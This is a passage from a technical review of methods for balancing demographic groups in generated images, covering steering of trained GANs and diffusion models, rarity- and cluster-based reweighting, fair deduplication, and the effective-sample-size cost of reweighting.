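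*Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to steer an already trained diffusion model towards rare images. The reward for each generated image depends on how sparsely populated its region of the training distribution is. A penalty keeps the model close to its original state, and training updates only a small set of added parameters. The method is meant to make diffusion models more accurate as classifiers, so it rewards rare images of any kind and does not target particular groups of people. *Boost-and-Skip* (2025) targets the same sparse regions without further training, by changing only how the model generates samples.

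## Leaving the data alone and steering the trained generator

Weighting and resampling act while the generator trains, and training takes far more computation than any other step in building one. d'Audiffret and colleagues needed 8.5 days on one graphics processor to train a small diffusion model on CelebA at 64 × 64 pixels, but only 2.9 hours to train the extra network that steers it. Gerych, Hickey and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debiasing Pretrained Generative Models by Uniformly Sampling Semantic Attributes* that many people who use a generator could not retrain it anyway, because its training images are proprietary or too numerous to handle.

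The desired proportions also depend on the use. Schoolbook publishers in Kenya and Norway will want different mixes of people in their illustrations, and someone testing a face recogniser may want equal shares. Weighting the training images builds one mix into the model, so changing group B's target from 50% to 30% means retraining. A method that steers the trained model can make the target an adjustable setting.

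Both objections are about convenience and cost. A more serious objection is that a generator may produce a skewed mix of groups even after training on balanced data.

### Balanced data, unbalanced faces

The main evidence comes from *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (Perera and Patel, 2023), which first examines diffusion models trained on datasets with their natural skew. When the training data was the 28,760 Black and white faces in FairFace, 57% of them white, the model's output was 66% white. On FFHQ, the share of women rose from 55% in the data to 58% in the output.

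They then drew balanced subsets of 300, 700, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 faces. The race subsets were half Black and half white, the gender subsets were half men and half women, and the age subsets were split equally among seven age bands. They trained a diffusion model and a GAN on each subset, generated as many faces as the subset contained, and classified them. They repeated the generation five times and averaged each group's share.

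The diffusion models trained on racially balanced faces strongly over-represented white faces, and the skew was extreme at 5,000 and 10,000 images. The GANs generated close to equal shares of each race at every size. The diffusion models' gender balance was erratic. Those trained on FFHQ generated mostly women at 300 and 10,000 images, more men at 1,000, and a fairly even mix at 700 and 5,000.

Classifier error is unlikely to explain the result. The race classifier was 97% accurate on real faces, so unless it did much worse on generated ones, its mistakes could account for only about 3 of the 8.5 points by which the white share rose on the full collection. The quality of the models is a bigger worry. At 10,000 images, the diffusion model's FID was 97 for white faces and 89 for Black faces, while the GAN's was 18 and 17. There is no particular reason to expect a diffusion model that fits its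 training images this badly to reproduce their proportions. By contrast, the large diffusion model that Zhang and colleagues trained on CelebA barely shifted the proportions of clear-cut attributes.

The experiment therefore shows that balanced data does not guarantee balanced output from a diffusion model trained on a few thousand faces, the kind of model a developer with a small, carefully balanced collection might have. It is much weaker evidence about well-trained models. But guidance can magnify a slight preference in those models too and unbalance their output, so there is a case for correcting the output directly.

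### Spreading samples evenly over a GAN's output

Anyone with a GAN's generator can change its output by choosing the random input $z$ differently. *MaGNET* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2022) does this to sample uniformly from the images a generator can make, without labels or retraining.

Their method rests on a geometric fact about common neural networks. The space of possible inputs divides into many small regions, and within each region the generator acts as a simple linear map, $G(z) = Az + b$, with its own $A$ and $b$. This map stretches volumes by the factor

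$$\sigma = \sqrt{\det(A^\top A)}.$$

Where $\sigma$ is large, the generator spreads a few inputs over a wide range of images, so those images are rare in its output. The remedy is to draw many inputs uniformly, compute $\sigma$ for each, and then draw again from this pool with probability proportional to $\sigma$. For StyleGAN2, a pool of 250,000 inputs was enough.

Suppose $z$ is a single number between 0 and 1, where values below 0.9 give images of group A and the rest give images of group B. If the two groups' images take up equal space in the output, the stretch is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, for A and 1/0.1, or 10, for B. Of 1,000 inputs, 900 give A images and 100 give B images, and each group's weights total 1,000, so the second draw produces equal shares. If A images take up three times as much space as B images, the second draw produces only 25% B. As with diversity weights, a group's new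 share depends on how varied its images are, and here the variation includes pose and background.

Humayun and colleagues report that MaGNET reduced gender bias by 41.2% in StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, but they warn that an even spread of images does not imply an even spread of attributes. MaGNET's guarantee also covers only what the generator has learned, and *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) points out that the method assumes the generator approximates the true range of images well enough.

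Tests by Gerych and colleagues support the warning. On a generator of circles and squares, MaGNET turned the former minority into the majority, leaving the output about as unbalanced as before. On a GAN trained on celebrity faces, it brought six racial groups closer to equal shares, lowering the divergence from 0.68 to 0.56. Polarity sampling, a later method by Humayun and colleagues, can favour either the generator's rare images or its typical ones. Favouring rare images lowered the divergence to 0.49, but favouring typical images also lowered it, to 0.57. If rarity alone explained the gains, favouring typical images should have made the skew worse.

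### Sampling evenly by group

Gerych and colleagues aim for equal shares of named groups among the generated images. They draw random inputs, generate an image from each and use a classifier to sort the inputs by the group it predicts for the image. Using an equal number of inputs from each predicted group would give equal shares if the classifier made no mistakes.

When a group is rare, even a good classifier makes enough mistakes to matter. Suppose a generator produces 900 images of group A and 100 of group B, and the classifier is right 95% of the time for either group. It labels 140 images as B, 45 of which are actually A, and 860 images as A, 5 of which are actually B. Drawing equally from the two sets yields only about 34% B images.

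The correction uses the classifier's known error rates. Let $E_{ij}$ be the probability that an image belongs to group $i$ when the classifier predicts group $j$, and let $\lambda_j$ be the share of draws from pile $j$. The true shares are then

$$P_i = \sum_j E_{ij}\,\lambda_j,$$

and the method picks the $\lambda$ that makes $P$ as even as possible. In the example, that means drawing about 27% of the inputs from the pile for A and 73% from the pile for B. With two groups, an exact solution exists whenever more than half of each pile is correct. With more groups, the best available mix may still be uneven. The error rates must suit the generated images, so rates from the classifier's own test data need adjusting for the generator's different mix.

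Finally, Gerych and colleagues train a small network, the mapper, to turn ordinary random inputs into inputs distributed like the balanced set. The generator stays the same. With the mapper, they do not have to generate and discard images at every use.

On the celebrity GAN, the mapper lowered the racial divergence from 0.68 to 0.41, the best result of the methods Gerych and colleagues compared, but the remaining skew is large. If the logarithms are natural and the other five groups have equal shares, the share of white faces fell from about 69% to about 57%. Gerych and colleagues suggest that most of the input space leads to white faces, so a mapper that slightly misses its target tends to produce another white face. They used the same race classifier to steer the generator and to score the results, and assumed it was accurate.

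The approach also works with some diffusion models, if the sampler always turns the same starting noise into the same image. On a diffusion model of celebrity faces, the divergence over three age groups fell from 0.411 to 0.130. The generator needs no group labels, but training the classifier requires labelled faces.

### Clusters found inside the model

Diffusion models allow intervention at every sampling step. SelfDebias, the three-stage method in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, is designed to balance the output without anyone specifying which attribute is skewed.

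The method starts by generating 2,000 images for a prompt and recording the activations in the model's narrowest layer at each step. These activations already contain information about what the image will show, but different attributes are mixed together. Splitting them directly into two clusters did not produce groups that matched men and women. The method therefore trains a small projector to predict the CLIP embedding of the finished image from the activations.

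Next, the method clusters the projected activations. It chooses the number of clusters by how well separated they are, then splits the larger ones again, up to a set depth.

During sampling, SelfDebias estimates how strongly each image in a batch belongs to each cluster and averages these estimates to get the batch's shares $P$. It compares them with target shares $U$ and adjusts the activations $h$ of each image to reduce the gap:

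$$\tilde{h} = h - \gamma\,\nabla_h\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, U),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the push. The model's own weights stay fixed.

The default target departs slightly from equal shares by giving a cluster at depth $d$ a weight of $1/(d+1)$, so that smaller subdivisions count for less. If men form one undivided cluster and women split into two, the weights are 1, ½ and ½, and the target for men is 50%. If women split into three, the target for men drops to 40%. The shape of the cluster tree therefore has an unintended effect on the final balance.

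The table shows the fairness discrepancy for faces from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The last column gives results for a competing method that learns the attribute from labels.

| Attribute | Unsteered | SelfDebias, two clusters | SelfDebias, many clusters | Guidance with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.317 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Race | 0.387 | – | 0.237 | 0.188 |
| Age | 0.488 | – | 0.272 | 0.194 |
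| All three combined | 0.385 | – | 0.297 | – |

A gender discrepancy of 0.317 corresponds to a split of about 72% to 28%, and 0.009 is practically even. Gender is easy to balance because it is the main division among these faces, so two clusters recover it almost automatically. For race and age, SelfDebias removed less than half of the discrepancy. The rival method did better, but it balanced one attribute at a time, while SelfDebias balanced them all at once.

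SelfDebias also reduced gender skew for occupations, using clusters from the single prompt "a photo of a person". On a measure where lower is better, skew fell from 0.78 to 0.18 for "doctor" and from 0.86 to 0.06 for "librarian". Reusing the clusters matters because preparing a new projector and new clusters for every prompt would be slow.

The evidence is weak for prompts with no obvious groups. With "a peaceful moment", 20 of 32 pictures had no people in them before steering and 16 of 32 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. SelfDebias can balance only what the model already generates, and its clusters may not match any group that people care about.

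### Naming the attribute in a sentence

Debias Anything, a method by d'Audiffret and colleagues, lets the user choose an attribute by describing it in short sentences, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man". A CLIP-style image–text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding. The difference between the two embeddings gives a direction, and an image's position along it measures how much better the image fits one sentence than the other. Attributes with more than two values need a sentence for each value and a neutral sentence for comparison.

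The score has to be available while the image is still mostly noise, because that is when the model determines gender and other coarse features. But the encoder was not trained on noisy images. Scoring the model's estimate of the clean image is unreliable at this stage, because early estimates are blurred averages of many possible images. d'Audiffret and colleagues instead train an adapter, a small network that predicts the clean image's embedding from the diffusion model's internal activations. Its training images need no attribute labels, and each generator needs only one adapter for all attributes.

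The adapter made the biggest difference for rare attributes. On CelebA, at the same guidance strength, steering through the adapter cut the discrepancy for eyeglasses from 0.614 to 0.320, while steering by the blurred guess cut it only to 0.573. For gender, the two methods did about equally well.

The method steers a whole batch at a time. It assigns each image a value so that the batch matches the target proportions, and it chooses the assignment with the highest total score, so that images go as far as possible to the value they already resemble. Suppose six faces score 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 and −0.10 on the direction from "man" to "woman", so that five are on course to become women. With a target of one half, the method pushes the first three towards "woman" and the last three towards "man", and only the fourth and fifth have to change course. It recomputes the assignment at every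 step.

The push itself changes the model's guess at the clean image, $D(x;\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is now the noise level:

$$\tilde{D}(x;\sigma) = D(x;\sigma) + w\,\sigma^2\,\nabla_x S(x;\sigma).$$

Here $S$ is the score for the assigned value and $w$ is the guidance strength. A second term counteracts the loss of variety that guidance causes. d'Audiffret and colleagues prove a bound on the error of using this score in place of an ideal classifier, but the bound contains the factor $e^{2w}$ and their values of $w$ range from 5 to 3,000, so the support for the method comes from the experiments.

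The next table gives the fairness discrepancies. The CelebA-HQ tests used a generator without text prompts. The Stable Diffusion results are averages over the four occupations of doctor, firefighter, nurse and receptionist.

| Generator and attribute | Unsteered | Debias Anything | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, gender | 0.257 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| CelebA-HQ, race | 0.606 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
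| CelebA-HQ, eyeglasses | 0.666 | 0.065 | 0.075 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, gender | 0.564 | 0.200 | 0.046 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, age | 0.752 | 0.206 | 0.049 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, race | 0.558 | 0.195 | 0.175 |

On CelebA-HQ, these figures mean that the output went from about 93% white to nearly even, and the share of people with glasses rose from about 3% to about 45%. The competing methods all had more information about the attribute, such as reference images or a separate training run for it. On Stable Diffusion, Debias Anything was the only method with a discrepancy below 0.21 for all three attributes, but two methods that rely on labels had a lower average, about 0.16 compared with its 0.20.

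Users do not seem to need carefully chosen wording. In a small test with six starting images, five different pairs of sentences for gender all changed the same two faces. The method can also work on attributes that the dataset has no label for, such as red hair, although the evidence is a handful of sample images.

### Training on the generator's own balanced output

Steering and retraining can be combined. Jain, Memon and Togelius (2023), in *Fair GANs through model rebalancing for extremely imbalanced class distributions*, draw a balanced set of images from a biased GAN and train a new GAN on it. They need only the generator and a classifier, not the original training images or a reference set.

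One method collects images of a rare group by feeding the generator random inputs until a classifier recognises a member of that group. It then makes small random changes to that input, keeps the variants that still produce the group, and repeats from those, always moving away from the starting point. This finds more members faster than random sampling. The method used a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ to create synthetic identities from six racial groups, then varied their pose, expression and lighting to make 13.5 million images in total.

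The fairness discrepancy fell from 0.4525 for the original generator to 0.0992 for one trained on the synthetic set. Adding a loss that penalises under-represented groups gave 0.0947, a difference within the measurement error. With the original data, that loss alone had almost no effect (0.4503), probably because the published version counts the classifier's yes-or-no decisions, which provide no gradient for training.

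Jain and colleagues also tried importance weights, using the classifier's predictions in place of group labels. The discrepancy stayed at 0.4588. In theory such weights should balance the output, and Choi and colleagues substantially reduced skew with estimated weights, so the failure may reflect this implementation. Still, it is a warning that weights that should work in theory can fail in a modern GAN.

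Jain and colleagues tested the approach more thoroughly on CIFAR-10, because a balanced version of that dataset exists for comparison. They reduced it to 20,431 images with very uneven classes. Their method cut the discrepancy from 0.228 to 0.028, the same as for a GAN trained on all 50,000 balanced images. But recall was 0.39, compared with 0.57 for that GAN. The new generator drew each class often enough but covered less of the variety within it.

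Unlike a steered model, the new GAN needs no intervention when someone uses it, but it requires a second full training run, and its group proportions are again fixed.

### What steering leaves undone

A strong argument for rebalancing the data instead is that steering works only when somebody runs it. Anyone who downloads a skewed open model gets the skew unless they also install the correction, choose the attributes and tune the strength. The strength needed varies widely by attribute. On CelebA, d'Audiffret and colleagues settled on 5 for gender and 200 for eyeglasses. They also acknowledge that a mechanism able to set a group's share to one half can set it to zero.

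Balancing by batch is also hard to apply when a user wants a single image. d'Audiffret and colleagues steered batches of 50 or 100 images, but a request for one portrait of a doctor is a batch of one, which can't be split evenly between men and women. The operator could pick the gender at random for each request, but would then lose the advantage of changing the gender of only those faces that need the least steering.

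Correcting one attribute can also disturb another. At the strongest setting for eyeglasses on CelebA, the gender discrepancy rose from 0.096 to 0.343, equivalent to the gender split going from roughly 57/43 to 74/26.

A more fundamental limit is what the model has learned. Guidance can make an unusual picture more likely, but it works poorly when the model almost never draws that picture by itself. The average discrepancy of 0.200 for gender on Stable Diffusion hides large differences between occupations. After steering, women made up 51% of the doctors and 57% of the firefighters, but 71% of the nurses and 77% of the receptionists. Seshadri and colleagues had found that an earlier version of Stable Diffusion drew women practically every time for those last two jobs.

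Reweighting the images cannot add ones that a collection lacks either, but it makes the network use more of its capacity on the rare ones it has. If there are too few of those, someone has to collect more. In *Data Bias Mitigation and Evaluation Framework for Diffusion-based Generative Face Models*, Yu, Betke and Bargal (2025) add KenyanFaceHQ, a curated collection of high-quality photographs of Black people, to the training data for face generators. Gerych and colleagues, whose method uses no real data, also say that developers should collect fair datasets where they can, and that steering does not excuse training on data they know to be biased.

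## Does rarity in the data pick out under-represented groups?

Diversity weights and cluster balancing work without labels or a reference set because they treat an unusual image as a sign of an under-represented group. This assumption can fail because members of a small group may look ordinary in the embedding, and unusual images may not belong to any group that anyone wants to see more often. Berns and colleagues could not have detected either problem in their tests of diversity weights, because the digits they used were already balanced.

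### Balanced clusters, unbalanced people

If k-means sorts the same 900 A and 100 B images into ten clusters of 100, nine containing only A and one containing only B, then drawing equally from every cluster gives each image a probability of 1/(10 × 100), or 1/1000. This is the same probability as before, so the split stays at 90/10.

K-means tends to give a larger group more clusters, so sampling equally from each cluster only partly balances the groups. It places its centres to minimise the total squared distance between each image and its nearest centre, which puts more centres in crowded regions. According to a classical result, when there are many centres in $d$ dimensions, their density is proportional to the density of images raised to the power $d/(d+2)$. Suppose groups A and B make up 90% and 10% of the images and occupy separate regions of equal size. In two dimensions, A gets $9^{1/2}$,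 or 3, times as many centres as B, so cluster balancing raises B's share to 25%. In ten dimensions, A gets $9^{10/12}$, or about 6.2, times as many, and B's share rises only to 14%.

Cluster balancing can also overshoot. Suppose A falls into two clusters of 450 and B into three clusters of about 33, perhaps because B's photographs come from three very different kinds of website. Each cluster supplies a fifth of the draws, so B's share rises to 60%, and each B image is drawn 13.5 times as often as each A image. A developer without labels doesn't know how many clusters each group fills, so can't predict B's new share.

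One remedy for the crowding is *hierarchical k-means*, which clusters the centres themselves repeatedly, flattening the distribution a little more at each level. *MarineSet* (2026), a collection of underwater sound recordings, used four levels of 6,000, 400, 40 and 10 clusters. By the rule above, four levels in ten dimensions would bring B to about 26%, and further levels would bring it closer to 50%. But as with MaGNET, an even spread gives equal shares only if both groups' images take up equal space.

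The number of available images also limits rebalancing. *MarineSet* takes at most $n$ images from each cluster and keeps smaller clusters whole, without repeating images. A developer who used this rule to choose 500 images from the two A clusters and three B clusters would take all 100 B images and 200 from each A cluster, so B would make up 20% instead of 60%.

The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the data. Chen et al. (2025), in *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, built a hierarchy of clusters from microscope images of tissue. Sampling evenly across clusters at one level left the selection almost as unbalanced as possible at the other level they studied, because the densest large clusters contained more of the small clusters. Small clusters also ran out of images, which left a significant imbalance in every selection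 larger than 1% of the data. The same arithmetic applies to photographs of people.

### Hats, bad crops and broken files

*Don't Play Favorites* (Um, Lee and Ye, 2023) measures rarity with a trained diffusion model instead of clusters. The method adds heavy noise to an image, uses the model to estimate the clean image in a single step, and measures the distance between the estimate and the original, called the minority score. The estimate is an average dominated by common images, so an unusual image loses more of its content and scores higher.

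In the 900/100 example, the score works very well if the groups differ in one respect and nothing else varies. When noise hides the image completely, the best guess is a tenth of the way from A to B. If the groups are a distance $\delta$ apart, the squared error is $0.01\delta^2$ for an A image and $0.81\delta^2$ for a B image, which is 81 times as much. If pose, lighting and background add an average squared error of $10\delta^2$ to every image, the averages become $10.01\delta^2$ and $10.81\delta^2$. B images then score only 8% higher, and the highest-scoring images are mostly those with unusual poses and backgrounds.

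In Um and colleagues' examples from CelebA, the lowest-scoring images are frontal faces, and the highest-scoring ones show features such as eyeglasses and hats. Both features are rare in CelebA, but few developers would call people wearing hats an under-represented group. Lee and colleagues' label-free score also favoured hats but not pale skin, although the two are about equally common in the dataset.

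Um and colleagues also compared generated faces with the most unusual real ones. Sampling steered by their score came closest, with an FID of 27.0, compared with 51.7 for sampling steered by labels for rare attributes and 75.1 for ordinary sampling. This suggests that faces with rare labelled attributes only partly overlap with the faces that look most unusual, though differences between the two steering methods could explain some of the gap.

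Rarity was more useful in the 13,640 brain scans. The rare scans include some with severe atrophy (loss of brain tissue), which doctors would want a model to represent. Brain scans vary much less in pose and background than web photographs do, so a rare scan is more likely to be rare because of disease.

On the web, the least typical images also include corrupt files and bad crops. *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-Represented Data* (Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes BRIDGE, a method that avoids them. BRIDGE trains networks that produce image embeddings, not image generators. After each round of training, it computes every image's average squared distance to its 100 nearest neighbours in the current embedding. It takes candidates between the 75th and 99th percentiles of this distance, then picks 500 that are far apart from one another. A ready-made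 diffusion model creates five variants of each, and training continues on the enlarged collection.

They exclude the top 1% because, although a variant of a rarer image is worth more, the diffusion model is less likely to make a faithful one. If the value grows as $d^\beta$ with the distance $d$ and the chance of success falls as $e^{-\mu d}$, their product is greatest at $d = \beta/\mu$, not at the largest distance. Laitenberger and colleagues didn't estimate $\beta$ or $\mu$, so the formula gives a reason to expect a best distance but can't be used to locate it.

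The table compares several ways of choosing images, tested on a version of the ImageNet photo collection with very uneven class sizes. It gives the average accuracy, over seven recognition tasks, of simple classifiers trained on the resulting embeddings.

| Images chosen from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 75th to 99th percentile, spread out | 42.3% |
| 50th to 99th percentile, spread out | 42.2% |
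| 1st to 99th percentile, spread out | 42.1% |
| Small clusters more often than large ones | 37.9% |
| The whole collection at random | 35.5% |
| The extreme tail | 34.3% |

Choosing images from a band that leaves out the extreme tail scored 7.8 to 8.0 points higher than choosing from the tail, which did no better than random choice. This is good evidence against giving the most weight to the rarest images, but weaker evidence that rarity is a useful guide, because the three bands performed equally well. Within each band, BRIDGE takes candidates near the most common distance. For the widest band, those should be fairly ordinary images, so the gain may come mostly from choosing images that differ from one another. Laitenberger and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate this effect from the effect of leaving out the tail. They also did not measure how faithful the variants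 were, so poor variants are only a likely reason for the tail's poor results.

The results do not apply directly to generators. When Laitenberger and colleagues trained without BRIDGE, average accuracy was 31.2% with a balanced version of the collection and 31.1% with an unbalanced version. Uneven classes barely lower this kind of network's accuracy, but a generator trained on them would reproduce the unevenness in its output. The study also did not test groups of people.

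### Gender, skin tone and age in embeddings

Whether clusters can match groups of people depends on the embedding. To infer gender and race in DataComp, Hong and colleagues used the Chicago Face Database, which contains portraits of 597 people, as a reference. The portraits' CLIP embeddings formed clear clusters by gender and race, but people of the same gender and race fell into several clusters. Classifying 160 held-out portraits by their nearest neighbours gave the right gender for all of them and the right race for 90.6%.

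These portraits are a favourable test because the photographers kept pose, lighting and background nearly constant. On web photographs, the gender of the nearest neighbours matched the gender assigned by Amazon's software for 95.4% of 5,514 faces. Those 5,514 were only the faces whose neighbours all had the same gender, about half of the total.

Image embeddings can contain an attribute without clustering by it. A classifier trained on labels can find a direction that accounts for very little of the variation among images, whereas k-means follows the directions that account for the most. *Deep Multi-Modal Structural Equations For Causal Effect Estimation With Unstructured Proxies* (2022) offers a way to see the difference. It reduced CLIP embeddings of faces to their main directions of variation and trained small networks on 500 images to predict attributes.

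| Attribute | 5 main directions | 50 main directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, accuracy | 94% | 95% |
| Ethnicity, accuracy | 58% | 77% |
| Age, share of variance explained | 0.45 | 0.58 |

The five main directions contain almost all the information about gender, but much of the information about ethnicity lies in smaller ones. The test set had only 100 images, so each accuracy is uncertain by several points. The pattern still agrees with SelfDebias, whose clusters balanced gender much better than race or age.

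Small groups are also harder for k-means to find because they are small. Suppose two groups are a distance $\delta$ apart, B's share is $p$, and some unrelated feature such as brightness follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With two clusters, separating the groups reduces the average squared distance by $p(1-p)\delta^2$, and separating dark from bright images reduces it by $(2/\pi)\sigma^2$. K-means therefore prefers the groups only if

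$$\delta > \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2/\pi}{p(1-p)}}.$$

$\delta$ must exceed about $1.6\sigma$ for a group that makes up half the collection, $2.7\sigma$ for one that makes up 10%, and about $8\sigma$ for one that makes up 1%. These thresholds leave out variation within each group along the line between the groups. More clusters would make it easier to isolate a small group, but they would also divide the large one further, as in the example with nine clusters of A and one of B.

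Deduplication tests this more directly on photographs of people. SemDeDup, a common method, embeds images, clusters them, and keeps only one image from each set of near-duplicates within a cluster. If pictures of the majority were more repetitive, this would raise the share of everyone else. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applied SemDeDup to 49,551 pictures of people from FACET, a dataset with labels for perceived gender, skin tone and age. The share of people outside the majority category fell for all three attributes, though only by about a percentage point (for gender, from 32.9% to 31.9%), and the drops were consistent over ten random clusterings. CLIP may place pictures of under-represented people closer together, which would lead SemDeDup to treat more of them as duplicates.

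Errors also differ between groups, but rare groups don't always have more of them. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) found that CLIP matched photographs with their captions more accurately for people with darker skin, although lighter skin was far more common. Caption writers often mention dark skin but not light skin, which may explain the result. *DINOv2* (2023), a study of a network trained on images without text, tested whether a classifier built on the network would give people of some groups labels such as "non-human" or "crime". It found no large differences across skin tones, but this doesn't show whether DINOv2's clusters separate people by skin tone.

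Unequal error rates matter most when a method infers each image's group and then balances the dataset using those labels. Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Without Labels*, started from a gender classifier that was right for 97.9% of men and 48.6% of women on a test set of mostly East Asian faces. In a collection of 900 men and 100 women, a classifier with those error rates would label about 49 women and 19 men as women. Drawing equally from the two labelled groups would raise the share of women from 10% to about 39%, but each woman the classifier recognised would be drawn about 14 times as often as each one it missed, so about half of the women would get practically none of the benefit.

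Dong and colleagues retrained the classifier on its own confident guesses about unlabelled faces, using equal numbers of guessed men and women. When the faces came from FairFace, whose mix is roughly even, this balancing raised women's accuracy from 54.1% to 77.3% and lowered men's from 97.4% to 82.4%. When the faces were all of East Asian women, balancing lowered women's accuracy from 74.6% to 44.1%, probably because every face the classifier had labelled as a man was a mistake, and balancing made those mistakes half of the training set. The method worked when the unlabelled faces were already balanced, which in effect makes them a reference set.

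### Groups that no list contains

One argument for ignoring categories is that a list of them may be incomplete, as in the soap dispenser example. Amini, Soleimany and colleagues add in *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure* that labelling every sensitive attribute takes a great deal of work, and that people bring their own biases to the choice of attributes. Their study is the best evidence for using rarity with photographs of people.

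They trained a network to detect faces and, at the same time, to summarise each face by a set of numbers from which a second network could rebuild it. These numbers, called latent variables, come to describe features such as skin colour or head pose without anyone naming them. For each latent variable $z_i$, the method counts how common each range of values is, $\hat{Q}_i$, and then selects a face $x$ with a probability proportional to

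$$\prod_i \frac{1}{\hat{Q}_i(z_i(x)) + \alpha},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ weakens the correction. Suppose one variable separates the 900 A images from the 100 B images. With $\alpha$ near 0, B would supply half the draws, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ it would supply about 36%.

Training batches drawn from CelebA in this way varied more in skin colour, as well as in pose, lighting and objects covering the face. Amini and colleagues report that the detector became more accurate overall and less biased on a test set with an even mix of genders and skin tones, made up of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. Sampling by rarity therefore helped groups that were not labelled during training.

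This weighting helps a detector more than a generator. A detector needs to find faces in bad light or behind sunglasses, so the extra weight on those images is useful. A generator trained with the same weights produces more badly lit and half-covered faces. The product in the formula makes this worse. If a tenth of the faces have an unusual pose and a tenth have unusual lighting, a face with both gets 81 times the weight of a face with neither when $\alpha$ is near 0, whatever its skin tone.

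A developer can also use rarity to find candidates and let people judge them. *RAIGen* (2026) breaks a text-to-image model's internal activity into many small units and gives the highest scores to those that are rarely active and respond to something distinctive. Each top-scoring unit tends to represent one recognisable feature, so someone can look at the images that activate it and decide whether the feature matters. Low-scoring units did not correspond to recognisable features for the prompt "A photo of a doctor". *RAIGen* attributes this to common attributes being spread over several correlated units, while rare ones are compact. If clusters behave the same way, a common group will fill many of them and a rare group few, so balancing the clusters will leave most of the skew in place.

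The evidence so far suggests that rarity is good for finding distinctive images but unreliable for setting the shares of groups. None of these experiments trained a generator on rarity-weighted photographs of people and then compared the group shares in its output with equal shares. Such weights might plausibly help unlisted groups in generated images, but this is untested, and the existing counts, for pale skin in CelebA and for deduplicated photographs in FACET, are discouraging.

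### Attributes named in words

A middle course is to name the attributes in words and use an image–text network to find them, as Debias Anything does when it steers a trained generator. *VariFace* (2024) applies the same idea to training data. It labels faces by comparing their CLIP embeddings with those of phrases such as "A photo of a Male face", using two words for gender, two for age and four for race. No one has to label any images, but the words limit what the method can balance. With only "Young" and "Old", it can't detect that middle-aged people are missing.

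Slyman and colleagues use a much longer list, 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. Their modification of SemDeDup, FairDeDup, tracks which of these descriptions the images kept so far match least well. It then keeps the image from the next set of near-duplicates that best matches that description. It does this separately in each cluster, so extra pictures of female nurses can't make up for missing pictures of female doctors.

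| Share of people outside the majority category | All images | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 32.9% | 31.9% | 32.3% |
| Skin tone | 51.3% | 50.5% | 51.1% |
| Age | 44.7% | 43.6% | 44.1% |

FairDeDup recovered about 40% of the loss for gender and age and almost three quarters of it for skin tone. It still left every share slightly below its original level, because it only chooses among near-duplicates and isn't designed to equalise shares.

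Slyman and colleagues then trained CLIP-style models on the web dataset LAION-400M after removing half of its images. Compared with SemDeDup, FairDeDup narrowed the average gap in accuracy between masculine- and feminine-looking people from 0.113 to 0.109, and the largest gap for any occupation or role from 0.346 to 0.298. But the average gap between middle-aged and younger people widened from 0.059 to 0.075, even though the list included age. These models classify and retrieve images, so the results don't show what a generator would produce.

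Methods that rely on words also inherit the errors of the network that interprets them. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) had CLIP choose labels for 10,000 faces from FairFace. CLIP gave crime-related labels such as "thief" to 16.5% of the male faces and 9.8% of the female ones, and to about 18% of people aged 20 or under. Adding the label "child" greatly reduced these errors for the youngest group. A group's results can thus depend on whether someone included a word for it, the weakness that methods without categories are meant to avoid.

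Clustering can also make a list of words less effective. Slyman and colleagues give the example of dancers whose photographs fall into two clusters, one of men and one of women. FairDeDup treats each cluster separately, so it can do little to balance men and women.

Whichever signal a developer uses, they can draw 400 images with the new weights before training and ask people to sort them by the groups that matter. This small check can reveal much about whether the signal picks out under-represented groups. For a group that makes up about half the images, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 10% from 50% or 60%. The check covers only the groups that the developer thinks to ask about.

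## What balance costs in image quality

Even weights that pick out exactly the right images cannot create new ones. If 100 photographs of group B have to supply half of what a generator learns, each of them counts five times as much as before. The effective sample size measures what this costs. It is the number of equally weighted images that would carry as much statistical information as the weighted set:

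$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The formula comes from comparing variances. If the per-image loss has variance $s^2$, the average over $n$ equally weighted images has variance $s^2/n$, while the weighted average has variance $s^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives $n_{\text{eff}}$.

In the 900/100 example, the weights add up to 1,000. Their squares add up to 900 × (5/9)² + 100 × 5², or about 2,778, and the 100 B images account for 90% of that sum. The effective sample size is 1,000²/2,778, or 360. Raising B's share from 10% to 25% instead of 50% leaves 800 effective images, more than twice as many.

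When the target is equal shares for two groups, the formula simplifies to

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{4}{1/n_A + 1/n_B},$$

which can never exceed four times the number of B images. Adding 8,100 more photographs of A would raise the effective size from 360 to only 396, whereas adding 100 more of B would raise it to 655.

The figure of 360 describes how precisely the data determine an average over both groups. The generator still learns from all 1,000 images, 900 from A and 100 from B, but training is noisier. The variance of a weighted update is about 2.8 times (1,000/360) that of an unweighted one, so a batch would have to be 2.8 times as large to compensate.

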